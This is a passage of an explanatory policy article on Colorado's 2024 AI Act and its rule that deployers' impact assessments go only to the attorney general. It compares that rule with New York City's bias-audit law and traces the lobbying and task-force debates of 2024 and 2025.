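# Colorado's AI Act and impact assessments disclosed only to the attorney general

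## What the 2024 Act required and who could see an impact assessment

The Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was a state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, called it the first law in the United States to regulate high-risk AI systems comprehensively. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law in May 2026, about six weeks before the duties in the 2024 Act were due to begin. The 2024 Act is still worth studying because any legislature that wants companies to examine their own AI systems has to decide who can read the results, and the Act set out one answer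 in detail. It required companies to write down what they knew about their systems' discrimination risks, and the state attorney general was the only outsider who could demand to see what they wrote.

### Whom and what the Act covered

The Act classified companies as developers, deployers, or both. A developer was a person (legally, this includes companies) doing business in Colorado that built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. A deployer was a person doing business in the state that used a high-risk AI system. A software firm that sells a résumé-screening tool would be a developer, and a hospital that uses it to screen nurses would be a deployer.

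The Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision. It defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets certain services or opportunities, or on their cost or terms. The areas covered were education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so a score that a human manager reads before deciding could qualify. The definition of high-risk excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded everyday tools such as spreadsheets and spam filters, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions.

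The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex, religion, limited proficiency in English or another characteristic that state or federal law protects. Rice and colleagues read the definition as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Disparate impact shows up in figures about groups, which a person who has just lost an apartment seldom has. The definition excluded a company's own testing of a system for bias, so a deployer did not break the law merely by running such tests.

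The Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment. The Act treated insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms as compliant, along with banks whose examiners hold them to equivalent standards.

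### The impact assessment

An impact assessment was the deployer's written account of a high-risk system, or of a comparable set of them. It had to contain at least:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits;
2. an analysis of any risks of algorithmic discrimination that the deployer knew of or could reasonably foresee, with the form the discrimination might take and what the deployer had done to reduce it;
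3. the categories of data that go into the system, and the outputs that come out;
4. an overview of the categories of data the deployer used to customize the system, if it did so;
5. any metrics used to evaluate the system's performance and known limitations;
6. transparency measures, including any that let consumers know the system is in use;
7. monitoring and user safeguards after deployment, including the deployer's process for dealing with problems that arise.

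The deployer had to include all of these things only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to" it. A company that buys a ready-made system may know little about it. The Act tried to address this by requiring developers to give deployers summaries of the types of training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how they had evaluated it for performance and for the mitigation of discrimination. But developers could withhold trade secrets, so an honest deployer might still have lacked some of the information it needed.

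The words "any metrics" also prescribed no particular test, so deployers could choose how to measure bias as long as they did it and documented it. Rice and colleagues contrasted this with New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates specific auditing practices and has drawn criticism for undeveloped standards and inappropriate metrics. Civil society advocates objected that companies might use Colorado's flexibility to declare their own systems non-discriminatory. The deployer wrote the assessment or paid a contractor to write it, and the Act required no outside auditor. The attorney general would have received a company's opinion of its own system, and a fairly thin document could probably have covered all seven headings.

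The original text applied from February 1, 2026, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved that date to June 30, 2026. A deployer had to complete an assessment for a high-risk system it deployed, renew it at least once a year, and complete another within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available. The text requires an assessment from any company "that deploys" a high-risk system without stating that the first one must be completed before launch. The law firm Hudson Cook's *Colorado Special Session Update* nevertheless interpreted it that way.

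A modification triggered the 90-day requirement for a new assessment only if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. If a system kept learning after launch, the resulting changes did not count if the deployer had predetermined them at the time of the initial assessment and the technical documentation included them. When a modification did count, the new assessment also had to state how far the deployer's actual use of the system had matched the uses its developer intended.

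Deployers had to keep the latest assessment, all earlier ones and all related records for at least three years after the system's final deployment. A lender that scored borrowers with one system from January 2027 to December 2031 would have had to keep them all until December 2034. An attorney general who requested them late in that period could have compared the lender's assessments from the first and last years of use.

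In return, if the attorney general sued a deployer that had complied with the deployer section and any rules the attorney general had added, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption by proving the contrary. Completing an impact assessment was not enough to earn the presumption, because the deployer had to comply with the whole section, including its requirement to notify consumers. The presumption also applied only to the attorney general's enforcement actions, so it would not have applied if a tenant sued under existing civil rights law. Under the Act's text, an assessment that frankly recorded a risk counted toward the presumption as much as one that found none, but it would also have shown the attorney general what to investigate.

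### How the attorney general could obtain an assessment

A deployer kept its impact assessment on file and had to disclose it only if the attorney general requested it under section 6-1-1703(9) of the Colorado Revised Statutes.

The attorney general could request the risk management policy, the impact assessment and the retained records from the deployer or its contractor. The subsection sets no threshold for a request, such as a complaint or a suspicion that the company has broken the law. Nothing obliged the attorney general to make a request.

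The recipient then had up to 90 days to hand over the documents in whatever form the attorney general prescribed. The attorney general could evaluate them for compliance with the Act.

The Colorado Open Records Act ordinarily lets the public request documents held by a state office. Subsection (9) exempts the policy, the assessment and the records, which "are not subject to disclosure" under that law, so the office could have refused a newspaper's request for them. The subsection does not expressly forbid the attorney general to describe an assessment in public or submit one to a court, and it leaves deployers free to publish their own. Nobody had occasion to settle how much the office could have disclosed on its own initiative.

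The company could also designate what it handed over as including proprietary information or a trade secret. If the assessment contained material covered by attorney-client privilege (confidential legal advice) or work-product protection (a lawyer's preparation for litigation), handing it over did not waive that protection. Without this rule, a company that shows a privileged memorandum to a regulator risks losing the privilege against everyone else, including people who might sue it.

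The attorney general could also require developers to disclose, within 90 days, the documentation they gave to deployers, and this documentation was likewise exempt from open records law.

### Whether a deployer could refuse

Subsection (8) let deployers withhold trade secrets and information that state or federal law protects from disclosure. This exemption covered disclosures required by "subsections (2) to (5) and (7)" but did not list subsection (9), which contains the attorney general's power. On the face of the text, a company could omit a trade secret from its website and its letter to a rejected applicant, but could not cite the secret to refuse the attorney general.

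Other parts of the Act fit this reading. The developer section also has a trade-secret exception that does not cover the subsection on requests from the attorney general. The clause on designating trade secrets would have served little purpose if companies could have removed the secrets before disclosure. *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Law* (Krasnow, 2024), a guide to the deployer's disclosure duties, repeats the list in subsection (8) and does not extend it to requests under subsection (9).

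A deployer might still have argued that it never had to write the secret down, because the list in subsection (8) includes subsection (3), which sets out what an assessment must contain. It could then have given the attorney general the full assessment with the secret never included. Rice and colleagues also describe the exemption more broadly, as a limit on the Act's "reporting and transparency requirements" in general, directly after they discuss the attorney general's requests. The list in subsection (8) seems to favor the attorney general, but no court ever tested that reading.

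Section 6-1-1705(3) lifted every obligation in the Act, including those in subsection (9), where compliance "would violate an evidentiary privilege" under Colorado law. This exception fits poorly with the provision that disclosure does not waive privilege, which assumes that companies will hand over privileged material. A deployer whose lawyers had drafted the discrimination analysis could have relied on the exception to withhold it. The deployer would have had to show that the privilege applied, because the Act put the burden of proving an exemption on whoever claimed it.

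### What other people received

Consumers and the general public did get information under the Act, in documents separate from the assessment.

Every deployer outside the small-business exemption had to post a statement on its website that anyone could read. The statement had to summarize the types of high-risk systems the deployer currently used, how it managed the risks of algorithmic discrimination from each, and, "in detail", the nature, source and extent of the information it collected and used.

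Deployers had to notify a person before using a high-risk system in a consequential decision about them. The notice had to state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language, and include contact details and directions to the website statement. If state privacy law gave the person a right to opt out of profiling, the notice had to mention that right too.

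If the decision went against the consumer, the deployer had to provide a second statement giving the principal reasons. The statement had to explain how and to what degree the system had contributed to the decision, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The consumer could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that withheld information as a trade secret had to tell the consumer and explain the basis for withholding it.

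A deployer had to send the attorney general one document without being asked, a notice due within 90 days of discovering that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The open-records exemption in subsection (9) covers the policy, the assessment and the records but does not mention these notices. A reporter's access to a notice would have depended on the general terms of the Colorado Open Records Act.

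Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which gave individuals no right to sue over violations. It also did not require the attorney general to report how many assessments the office had requested, what they showed, or what resulted from them.

### Two landlords

A hypothetical landlord with 400 employees uses a vendor's system to score rental applicants. The landlord is a deployer of a high-risk system because housing is on the Act's list of consequential decisions and the score can change the outcome. Its assessment records that applicants with limited English receive lower scores on average, and that the landlord responded by having a manager recheck borderline cases.

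An applicant would learn beforehand that the system was in use. If rejected, the applicant would get the main reasons, how the score contributed, and the type and source of the data behind it, such as a credit file and a record of past evictions. The applicant could correct a mistaken eviction record and appeal. None of these notices had to mention the gap in scores between groups. An applicant who sued under existing civil rights law might have sought the assessment through the court, but the Act itself gave applicants no way to get it. Rice and colleagues listed as unsettled whether individuals could base a civil rights claim on information disclosed under the Act.

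A journalist could read the landlord's website statement, which would name the type of system and might describe the second look by managers as a way of handling risk. The vendor had to post a similar summary of the high-risk systems it offered. The journalist could also ask applicants to share their letters, but could not get the assessment by requesting it from the attorney general.

The attorney general could obtain the assessment containing the finding, every earlier assessment, the underlying records and the risk management policy. The office could also demand documentation from the vendor on training data, limitations and evaluation. If the landlord concluded that the lower scores amounted to unlawful discrimination, it would also have to notify the office within 90 days. Otherwise, the attorney general would learn of the lower scores only by asking.

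The Act exempted a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, such as a landlord with 30, if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and used a system that continued learning from other sources of data. Rice and colleagues traced the exemption to the Connecticut bill on which Colorado modeled its Act. Senator Maroney of Connecticut had said the exemption in that bill was meant to help small businesses with limited resources, which often use off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. Rice and colleagues noted that the Federal Trade Commission had taken a different view in 2023, when it acted against the drugstore chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

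The small landlord did not have to write an impact assessment, run a risk management program or post a website statement. It still owed reasonable care, the notices to applicants and, if it discovered discrimination, a notice to the attorney general. If the developer had completed an impact assessment and given it to the landlord, and it contained substantially similar information to what the landlord's own would have, the exemption also required the landlord to make it available to consumers. This was the only way the Act let consumers see an assessment. The Act defined a consumer as any individual who lives in Colorado, so a Denver journalist could arguably have used this provision too.

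So an applicant rejected by the small landlord might read an assessment of the same product that the large landlord uses, while the large landlord's own assessment stays in its files. How often this would have happened depended on vendors. They had to give deployers the information needed for an assessment, but they didn't have to write a full assessment themselves, and model cards or dataset cards (short technical summaries of a system or its data) could be enough. If the vendor supplied no assessment, the small landlord apparently had nothing to show and kept its exemption. A vendor's assessment would also describe the product across all its customers, and might well miss a problem specific to one landlord's applicants. A request from the attorney general to the small landlord would turn up no assessment, so the attorney general would have had to go to the vendor for its documentation.

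## Arguments for and against keeping the assessments from the public

The 2024 Act exempted impact assessments from the Colorado Open Records Act, and the clause that did so gives no reason. The best case for the exemption probably rests on four premises:

1. Companies write more candidly when they know the public will not read the result.
2. Assessments contain trade secrets, or details that would help people game the system.
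3. The attorney general will request and read enough assessments to deter violations.
4. Website summaries and individual notices give the public what it needs.

This argument is a reconstruction. Trade groups argued that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help bad actors, but none of the groups discussed below combined all four claims.

### Candor

Suppose an employer finds that its screening tool rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones. A written record of this would help a plaintiff's lawyer, so the employer has a reason to word it vaguely or avoid checking for such disparities at all. Disclosing the assessment only to the attorney general reduces the risk.

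Some evidence for this comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to post a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), several audit firms describe clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Fines under the city law could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a federal action or a private discrimination suit could cost far more, and a posted audit could be used as evidence in either. Lawyers may therefore have advised their clients that breaking the posting rule was safer.

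Those clients did commission the audits, though. The accounts suggest that companies avoid publishing bad results, but they don't show that companies report results more frankly in private.

A harder objection is that the attorney general, who could read the assessments, was also the only person who could sue under the Act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), the nonpartisan estimate of the law's cost to the state, gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. A company with something to hide therefore had good reason to fear disclosure to the attorney general. The presumption of reasonable care offset that fear somewhat. A deployer that found a problem and fixed it would probably have been safer writing a frank assessment. But a deployer that carried on despite finding a problem still had reason to be vague, and outsiders would most want to see that deployer's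 assessment.

### Trade secrets and gaming

The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, came closest to making this argument. In April 2024 it testified against the bill as introduced, objecting to making developers publish on their websites how they manage discrimination risks, a requirement the final Act kept. It said that readers might misconstrue the information, which could expose developers to liability, and that details about how a system works might be useful to "bad actors". Its argument is stronger against publishing full assessments, since these describe a system's inputs and safeguards. For example, a lender's assessment might reveal which signals mark an application as fraudulent.

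But this argument only justifies redacting the sensitive parts of an assessment. New York's audits report how often a tool selects people from each group, without explaining how it scores them. Knowing that women advance at 80% of the rate for men wouldn't help an applicant raise her own score.

One objection to publishing redacted assessments is that the company would choose what to black out, and nobody outside could check the choice. Consumer Reports made a similar complaint about the Act's existing trade-secret clause, warning that companies could "hide evidence of discrimination" by labeling it a secret. A redaction rule would need an official to review the redactions, which would add work for the attorney general's office when it was getting no extra staff.

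### Whether the attorney general would ask

Deployers did not file their assessments with anyone, so the attorney general had to decide whom to ask. Colorado Legislative Council Staff concluded that the Act required no appropriation. They expected the workload of the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, to increase "minimally" to the extent that people filed complaints. The department would also receive developers' reports of discrimination, and it would prioritize investigations within its available resources. The staff noted that the attorney general could request documents, but they assigned no staff time or money to requesting or reading assessments. In estimating the effect on the courts, they assumed that developers and deployers would obey the law.

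The state's Judicial Department, which would have been a deployer, estimated that it needed $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions in the first year, mostly in probation services. The analysts thought the department was reading the definition of an AI system too broadly and did not adopt the figure. Even if heavily discounted, this estimate of one agency's own costs contrasts sharply with the zero budgeted for supervising every deployer in Colorado.

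A fiscal note counts only new spending, so it leaves out any lawyers the attorney general reassigns from other work. Sending a request takes little time, but reading the assessment properly takes longer. If Colorado had 5,000 deployers with one system each (an invented number) and the office read 50 assessments a year at random, a deployer could expect a request about once a century. Random requests on that scale would deter almost nobody, so deterrence would depend on how well the office could pick its targets.

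Website statements would have been one of three kinds of lead for the attorney general. They would have shown which companies used which types of system, so an investigator could have listed, say, large landlords that score tenants, but they would not have shown which companies had a problem. A company that decided its tool was not a "substantial factor" in decisions would have posted nothing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called this a "catch-22" in its testimony on the introduced bill, because regulators cannot challenge a company's claim to be exempt if they don't know the tool exists. CDT asked for a definition covering any use that could alter the outcome of a decision. The final Act included one, but companies still judged for themselves whether their tools met it.

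The Act entitled rejected people to reasons, so their complaints would have been better informed than usual, but they would seldom have had enough information to reveal disparate impact. New York's experience is also discouraging, since Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the city under Local Law 144 when they published.

Discrimination notices were the attorney general's most promising lead. Deployers had to check each system for algorithmic discrimination every year, which made them more likely to have something to report. Rice and colleagues describe a parallel duty on developers. If a developer's own testing or a credible report from a deployer pointed to discrimination, the developer had 90 days to alert the attorney general and all known deployers. One such notice could have led the office to every customer of a faulty product. But a deployer's cautious legal department might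 have taken a long time to conclude that discrimination had occurred.

The attorney general's office could have used its power most effectively by reviewing one industry at a time. The Act did not require it to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, so it could have asked twenty landlords for their assessments and compared them. Companies in that industry might well have taken more care, but those in other industries would have had little reason to expect a request.

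Both sides doubted the state's capacity. CDT described the officials who would enforce the bill as understaffed and facing many other demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that no agency ever has enough resources to pursue every violation, and that industries often "capture" their regulators. On the industry side, SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed* reported concerns about whether Colorado had the infrastructure for the oversight its law required. The premise that the state has enough capacity looks the weakest of the four, and the others matter much less without it, because a candid assessment that nobody requests protects people only if writing it changes what the company does.

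EFF saw value in the "proactive duty" that assessments place on companies to find and solve problems before an affected person comes forward. That duty would apply even if no one outside the company read the assessment, although the company would have less incentive to do the work well.

### What the notices left out

The notices did not have to include the comparisons between groups that would reveal disparate impact. To fix this, CDT proposed putting the results of the latest impact assessment, or a link to them, in the notice that people receive before a decision.

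New York's experience gives some reason to doubt that publishing the assessments would help applicants. Wright and colleagues had students look for posted audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, and the students often failed to find them after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the audits they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most rejected tenants would probably benefit more from a letter giving reasons and a chance to correct a mistaken eviction record than from a table of selection rates.

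But tenant organizations, reporters, researchers and lawyers could read such a table on applicants' behalf. The Act gave these groups only a summary written by the company.

### The case for publication

The best evidence that outsiders learn something from published audits is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities. They collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

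The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's ratio is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", US regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Most of the posted audits looked acceptable by this standard. The researchers examined applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data and showed that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 once those people were counted.

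Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and none of them advanced. If they were all women, the women's rate would drop to 45 in 150, or 0.3, and the ratio to 0.6. An official who checks only that a company has posted an audit will miss this possible disparity.

In principle, the Colorado attorney general could have requested assessments and run the same analysis on them. In New York, six researchers spent hundreds of hours doing it, at no cost to the city, and released the data and code for others to use.

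Publishing the assessments also helps people who think a system has wronged them. If rejected tenants can read a landlord's own finding that their group scored lower, then before paying a lawyer they know roughly what a lawsuit might uncover.

The remaining argument is about companies assessing their own systems. CDT told the Colorado senators that vendors had already published misleading impact assessments, in which they seemed to cherry-pick data or had hired a third party and given it only partial access. It wanted auditors to have full access to the system and to have had no job or financial interest in the company during the previous five years. Publication had not stopped these vendors from issuing misleading assessments, though it did let critics see the problem. A state could require independent review and still keep the results confidential.

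### What advocates and industry objected to in Colorado

CDT objected directly to secrecy when it asked that people be shown the results, but most of the other criticism from advocates was about other issues. When Governor Polis signed the bill, Consumer Reports praised it and asked legislators to narrow the trade-secret clause, strengthen enforcement and fix the exemption for "narrow procedural" tasks, which it feared companies would stretch to cover résumé screening. It did not mention the open-records exemption. A consumer advocate quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024) disliked the weak enforcement, the small-business exemption and the trade-secret exemption.

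EFF most wanted a private right of action. It argued that Illinois and Texas give people similar legal rights over their biometric data, but that people in Illinois benefit far more from them in practice because they can sue. It also wanted to remove the rebuttable presumption, which it said might make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. That worry seems overstated, because the Act limited the presumption to cases brought by the attorney general.

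In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center counted impact assessments and reporting to the attorney general among the "important safety and testing requirements" that Colorado was giving up with the 2026 replacement. So at least one privacy group thought disclosure to a regulator alone was worth having.

The complaints about the trade-secret clause are also partly about secrecy, but they concern what companies could leave out of notices and website statements. The legislature could have deleted the clause and still kept every assessment closed to the public.

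Industry was split on the assessments themselves. BSA (2024), which represents business software companies such as Microsoft and Workday, told the Senate that impact assessments were an important tool for accountability and that companies already wrote similar documents under state privacy laws, which they could readily adapt. It praised the bill for leaving enforcement to the attorney general and ruling out private lawsuits. It objected more narrowly to disclosure, asking to delete the duty to report discrimination, partly because one customer's discriminatory use of a system is weak evidence of how others use it. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to the state's AI task force that September, again welcomed the assessments and asked for a clearer reporting threshold.

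The Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. It objected to disclosure, called "reasonable care" vague for a technology that changes so fast, and said compliance costs would fall hardest on small and medium-sized firms.

By December 2024 some business groups were objecting to the attorney general's access as well. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed that the office could request an assessment only with "reasonable cause" to believe the company had broken the law. They would also have:

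- ended self-reporting of discrimination by deployers;
- added a clause that nothing in the Act required anyone to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, which on its face would have covered requests from the attorney general;
- allowed deployers to discard records three years after completing an assessment, even if the system was still running;
- replaced the explanation owed to a rejected person with a statement that AI had been a substantial factor and that they could report concerns to the attorney general.

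The groups argued that a reasonable-cause test would match other compliance regimes and keep requests tied to real investigations. They proposed a formal channel for consumer complaints to supply the cause, but the complaints would have come from people who had just lost their right to an explanation. The test would also have made the industry-wide comparison described above impossible, because the attorney general would have needed cause before making a request and so could not have used requests to find out where the problems were.

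BSA later welcomed the removal of disclosure to the attorney general as one of the "notable improvements" in the 2026 replacement bill. Industry's comments in 2024 were mostly about cost, vagueness and liability, but some in the industry did object to disclosure, even to a regulator required to keep the documents out of public files.

### How other laws handle disclosure

| Law | What companies file routinely | What the regulator can demand | What the public sees |
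|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Notices of discrimination | The full assessment, within 90 days | A summary of systems and risk management |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Nothing | The full assessment, within 30 days | No part of the assessment |
| California privacy regulations | A yearly summary and attestation | The full report, within 30 days | No part of the assessment |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Nothing | No power to demand audits in advance of a complaint | A summary of the bias audit |

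The Colorado Privacy Act is the law most similar to the 2024 Act. It requires companies to write data protection assessments for activities such as selling personal data or processing sensitive data. Under *Section 4 CCR 904-3-8.06* of the Code of Colorado Regulations, companies must give an assessment to the attorney general within 30 days of a request, compared with 90 days under the 2024 Act. The rule does not require the attorney general's office to report how often it requests assessments, so the existence of this power is not evidence that it deters anyone.

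California's regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information, including automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Each year, businesses must send the California Privacy Protection Agency a short filing with the number of assessments they carried out and the categories of personal information involved. An executive must attest to the filing under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state attorney general can then ask for the full reports. The first filings are due in April 2028, so there is no track record yet, but they would give California a list of companies that say they have carried out assessments, which Colorado's attorney general lacked.

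New York City chose publication, so researchers could measure some of the results. For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

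These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

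The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, although audit firms had told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Either selective posting or faulty measurement would explain the pattern.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance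 vendor RiskTemplate, reports that the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

Supporters of confidentiality could fairly cite New York as evidence that a duty to publish can lead employers to hide bad results, but it is much weaker evidence that secrecy works better. The city let employers decide whether they were covered, relied on complaints and enforced poorly, and any of these could have produced low posting rates even if employers did not fear publicity. Colorado's 2024 Act also let deployers decide whether they were covered, and it risked poor enforcement. Its attorney general could demand documents, a power New York's enforcers lacked, and so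 could have obtained an unflattering assessment that a New York employer would have left unposted. But if Colorado deployers had neglected their assessments, no team of students could have counted the gaps, and the public would have had to rely on the attorney general to notice and report the neglect.

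## Lobbying, failed amendments and the delay, 2024 to 2025

### The Connecticut model and the early drafts

Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the 2024 Act and took inspiration from Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, according to *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), a Colorado Sun story carried by KUNC. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the legislation to an earlier source, a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organized by the Future of Privacy Forum. Connecticut's bill stalled in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont said he would veto it. The governors of California and Virginia later vetoed similar bills, leaving Colorado as the only state with such a law.

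Rodriguez introduced the bill as its only sponsor. By May 2024 five more senators had joined him, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel were sponsoring it in the House.

The introduced bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), already exempted impact assessments from the Colorado Open Records Act. It let the attorney general demand an assessment only if it was "relevant to an investigation". The Colorado General Assembly's amended text from May 2024 removed that condition but still gave the public no access. It also added the 90-day deadline and the clause that let companies designate trade secrets. The bill texts do not show who asked for these changes.

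The first draft also let district attorneys enforce the law, and it had no small-business exemption for deployers. Both points had changed by May.

The first draft let companies withhold anything "confidential or proprietary" from required disclosures. Consumer and labor groups considered this unacceptable, according to the Public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a slide presentation from December 2024. As a compromise, the final Act narrowed the exemption to a trade-secret clause and required companies to tell consumers about anything withheld. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill, according to the same slides. By the time it passed, Consumer Reports and CDT were urging Polis to sign it, and CDT's Matt Scherer called it "much-needed baseline legislation".

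### A signature with reservations

Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect. The Consumer Technology Association had asked him to reject it. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*, a law firm's summary, he accepted the aim of preventing discrimination but feared that such a broad law would hold back innovation in Colorado. He asked legislators to refine the definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions" and to revisit the compliance structure. He also wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. None of these reservations concerned who could read the impact assessments.

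A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a group of trade associations thanked him for his concerns but complained that the "overwhelming majority" of their own "remain unaddressed". In June, within weeks of the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising to revise the law and "minimize unintended consequences". Rodriguez was the Act's sponsor and Phil Weiser, the attorney general, was its only enforcer, so their promise gave companies good reason to put off preparing for the Act.

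### The task force

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had the job of proposing changes. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) formed it in House Bill 24-1468 by renaming an existing task force on facial recognition and enlarging it from 15 members to 26. Rodriguez was chair and Titone was vice chair. The members included Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, and Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet. Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, were on the other side. Tatiana Rice, whose policy brief for the Future of Privacy Forum described the Act, was also a member.

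Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. At the October meeting it heard from ten businesses and business groups, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, and from three public interest or academic speakers.

In December the two sides presented rival amendments. Mark Champoux, speaking for the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, asked for narrower definitions, a chance to cure violations before enforcement, the reasonable-cause test, and an end to self-reporting (*Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, 2024). The reasonable-cause test would have restored a condition like the one in Rodriguez's first draft, but stricter, since a document can be relevant to an investigation before anyone has good grounds to suspect a violation.

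The business groups' written proposals would also have turned the rebuttable presumption into a firm rule, so that a deployer that met the Act's requirements would count as having used reasonable care. If a company's paperwork was complete, the attorney general could not have argued that it had been careless, even if its assessment recorded a serious problem. Chamber of Progress, another tech industry association, went further and objected to regulating a technology at all, because it thought AI was almost impossible to define without including all consumer software.

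Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups answered them in a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), saying they were "pleased to see Colorado taking steps toward careful AI regulation". In their presentation, the groups asked for an outright ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, a private right of action, enforcement by district attorneys and a tighter small-business exemption. They also backed CDT's request to show people the results of the latest impact assessment, and proposed doing so on a public web page.

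This was the most direct challenge to the secrecy of assessments in 2024 or 2025. The groups wanted only the results made public, not the full assessments, and their slides did not mention the open-records exemption. They also argued that nothing the Act required companies to publish or file could plausibly be a trade secret.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's February *Report and Recommendations* (2025) mostly sorted the disagreements by how hard they would be to resolve. Members thought that, with more time, they could agree on when deployers should have to write assessments. Disclosure to the attorney general looked harder to settle. Whether stakeholders would accept changes to it might depend on changes to the notices and explanations given to consumers, so a deal could have traded less reporting to the state for more information to individuals. The task force listed trade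 secrets, the duty of care and the small-business exemption among the issues with "firm disagreement", on which it made no substantive recommendations. It did not list publication of assessments as an issue.

Task force members disagreed sharply about disclosure at the last hearing. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes industry advocates warning that disclosure could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Public interest members replied that the requirements existed to check compliance. This warning applies more to the website statements than to the impact assessments, which competitors would not have seen. But Fisher Phillips reports that some industry representatives thought reporting to the attorney general could also expose trade secrets.

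Weiser told Privacy Daily that his office would make rules after lawmakers had finished changing the Act (*Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues*, 2025). Deployers therefore had no official guidance on what a good assessment looked like.

### Senate Bill 25-318
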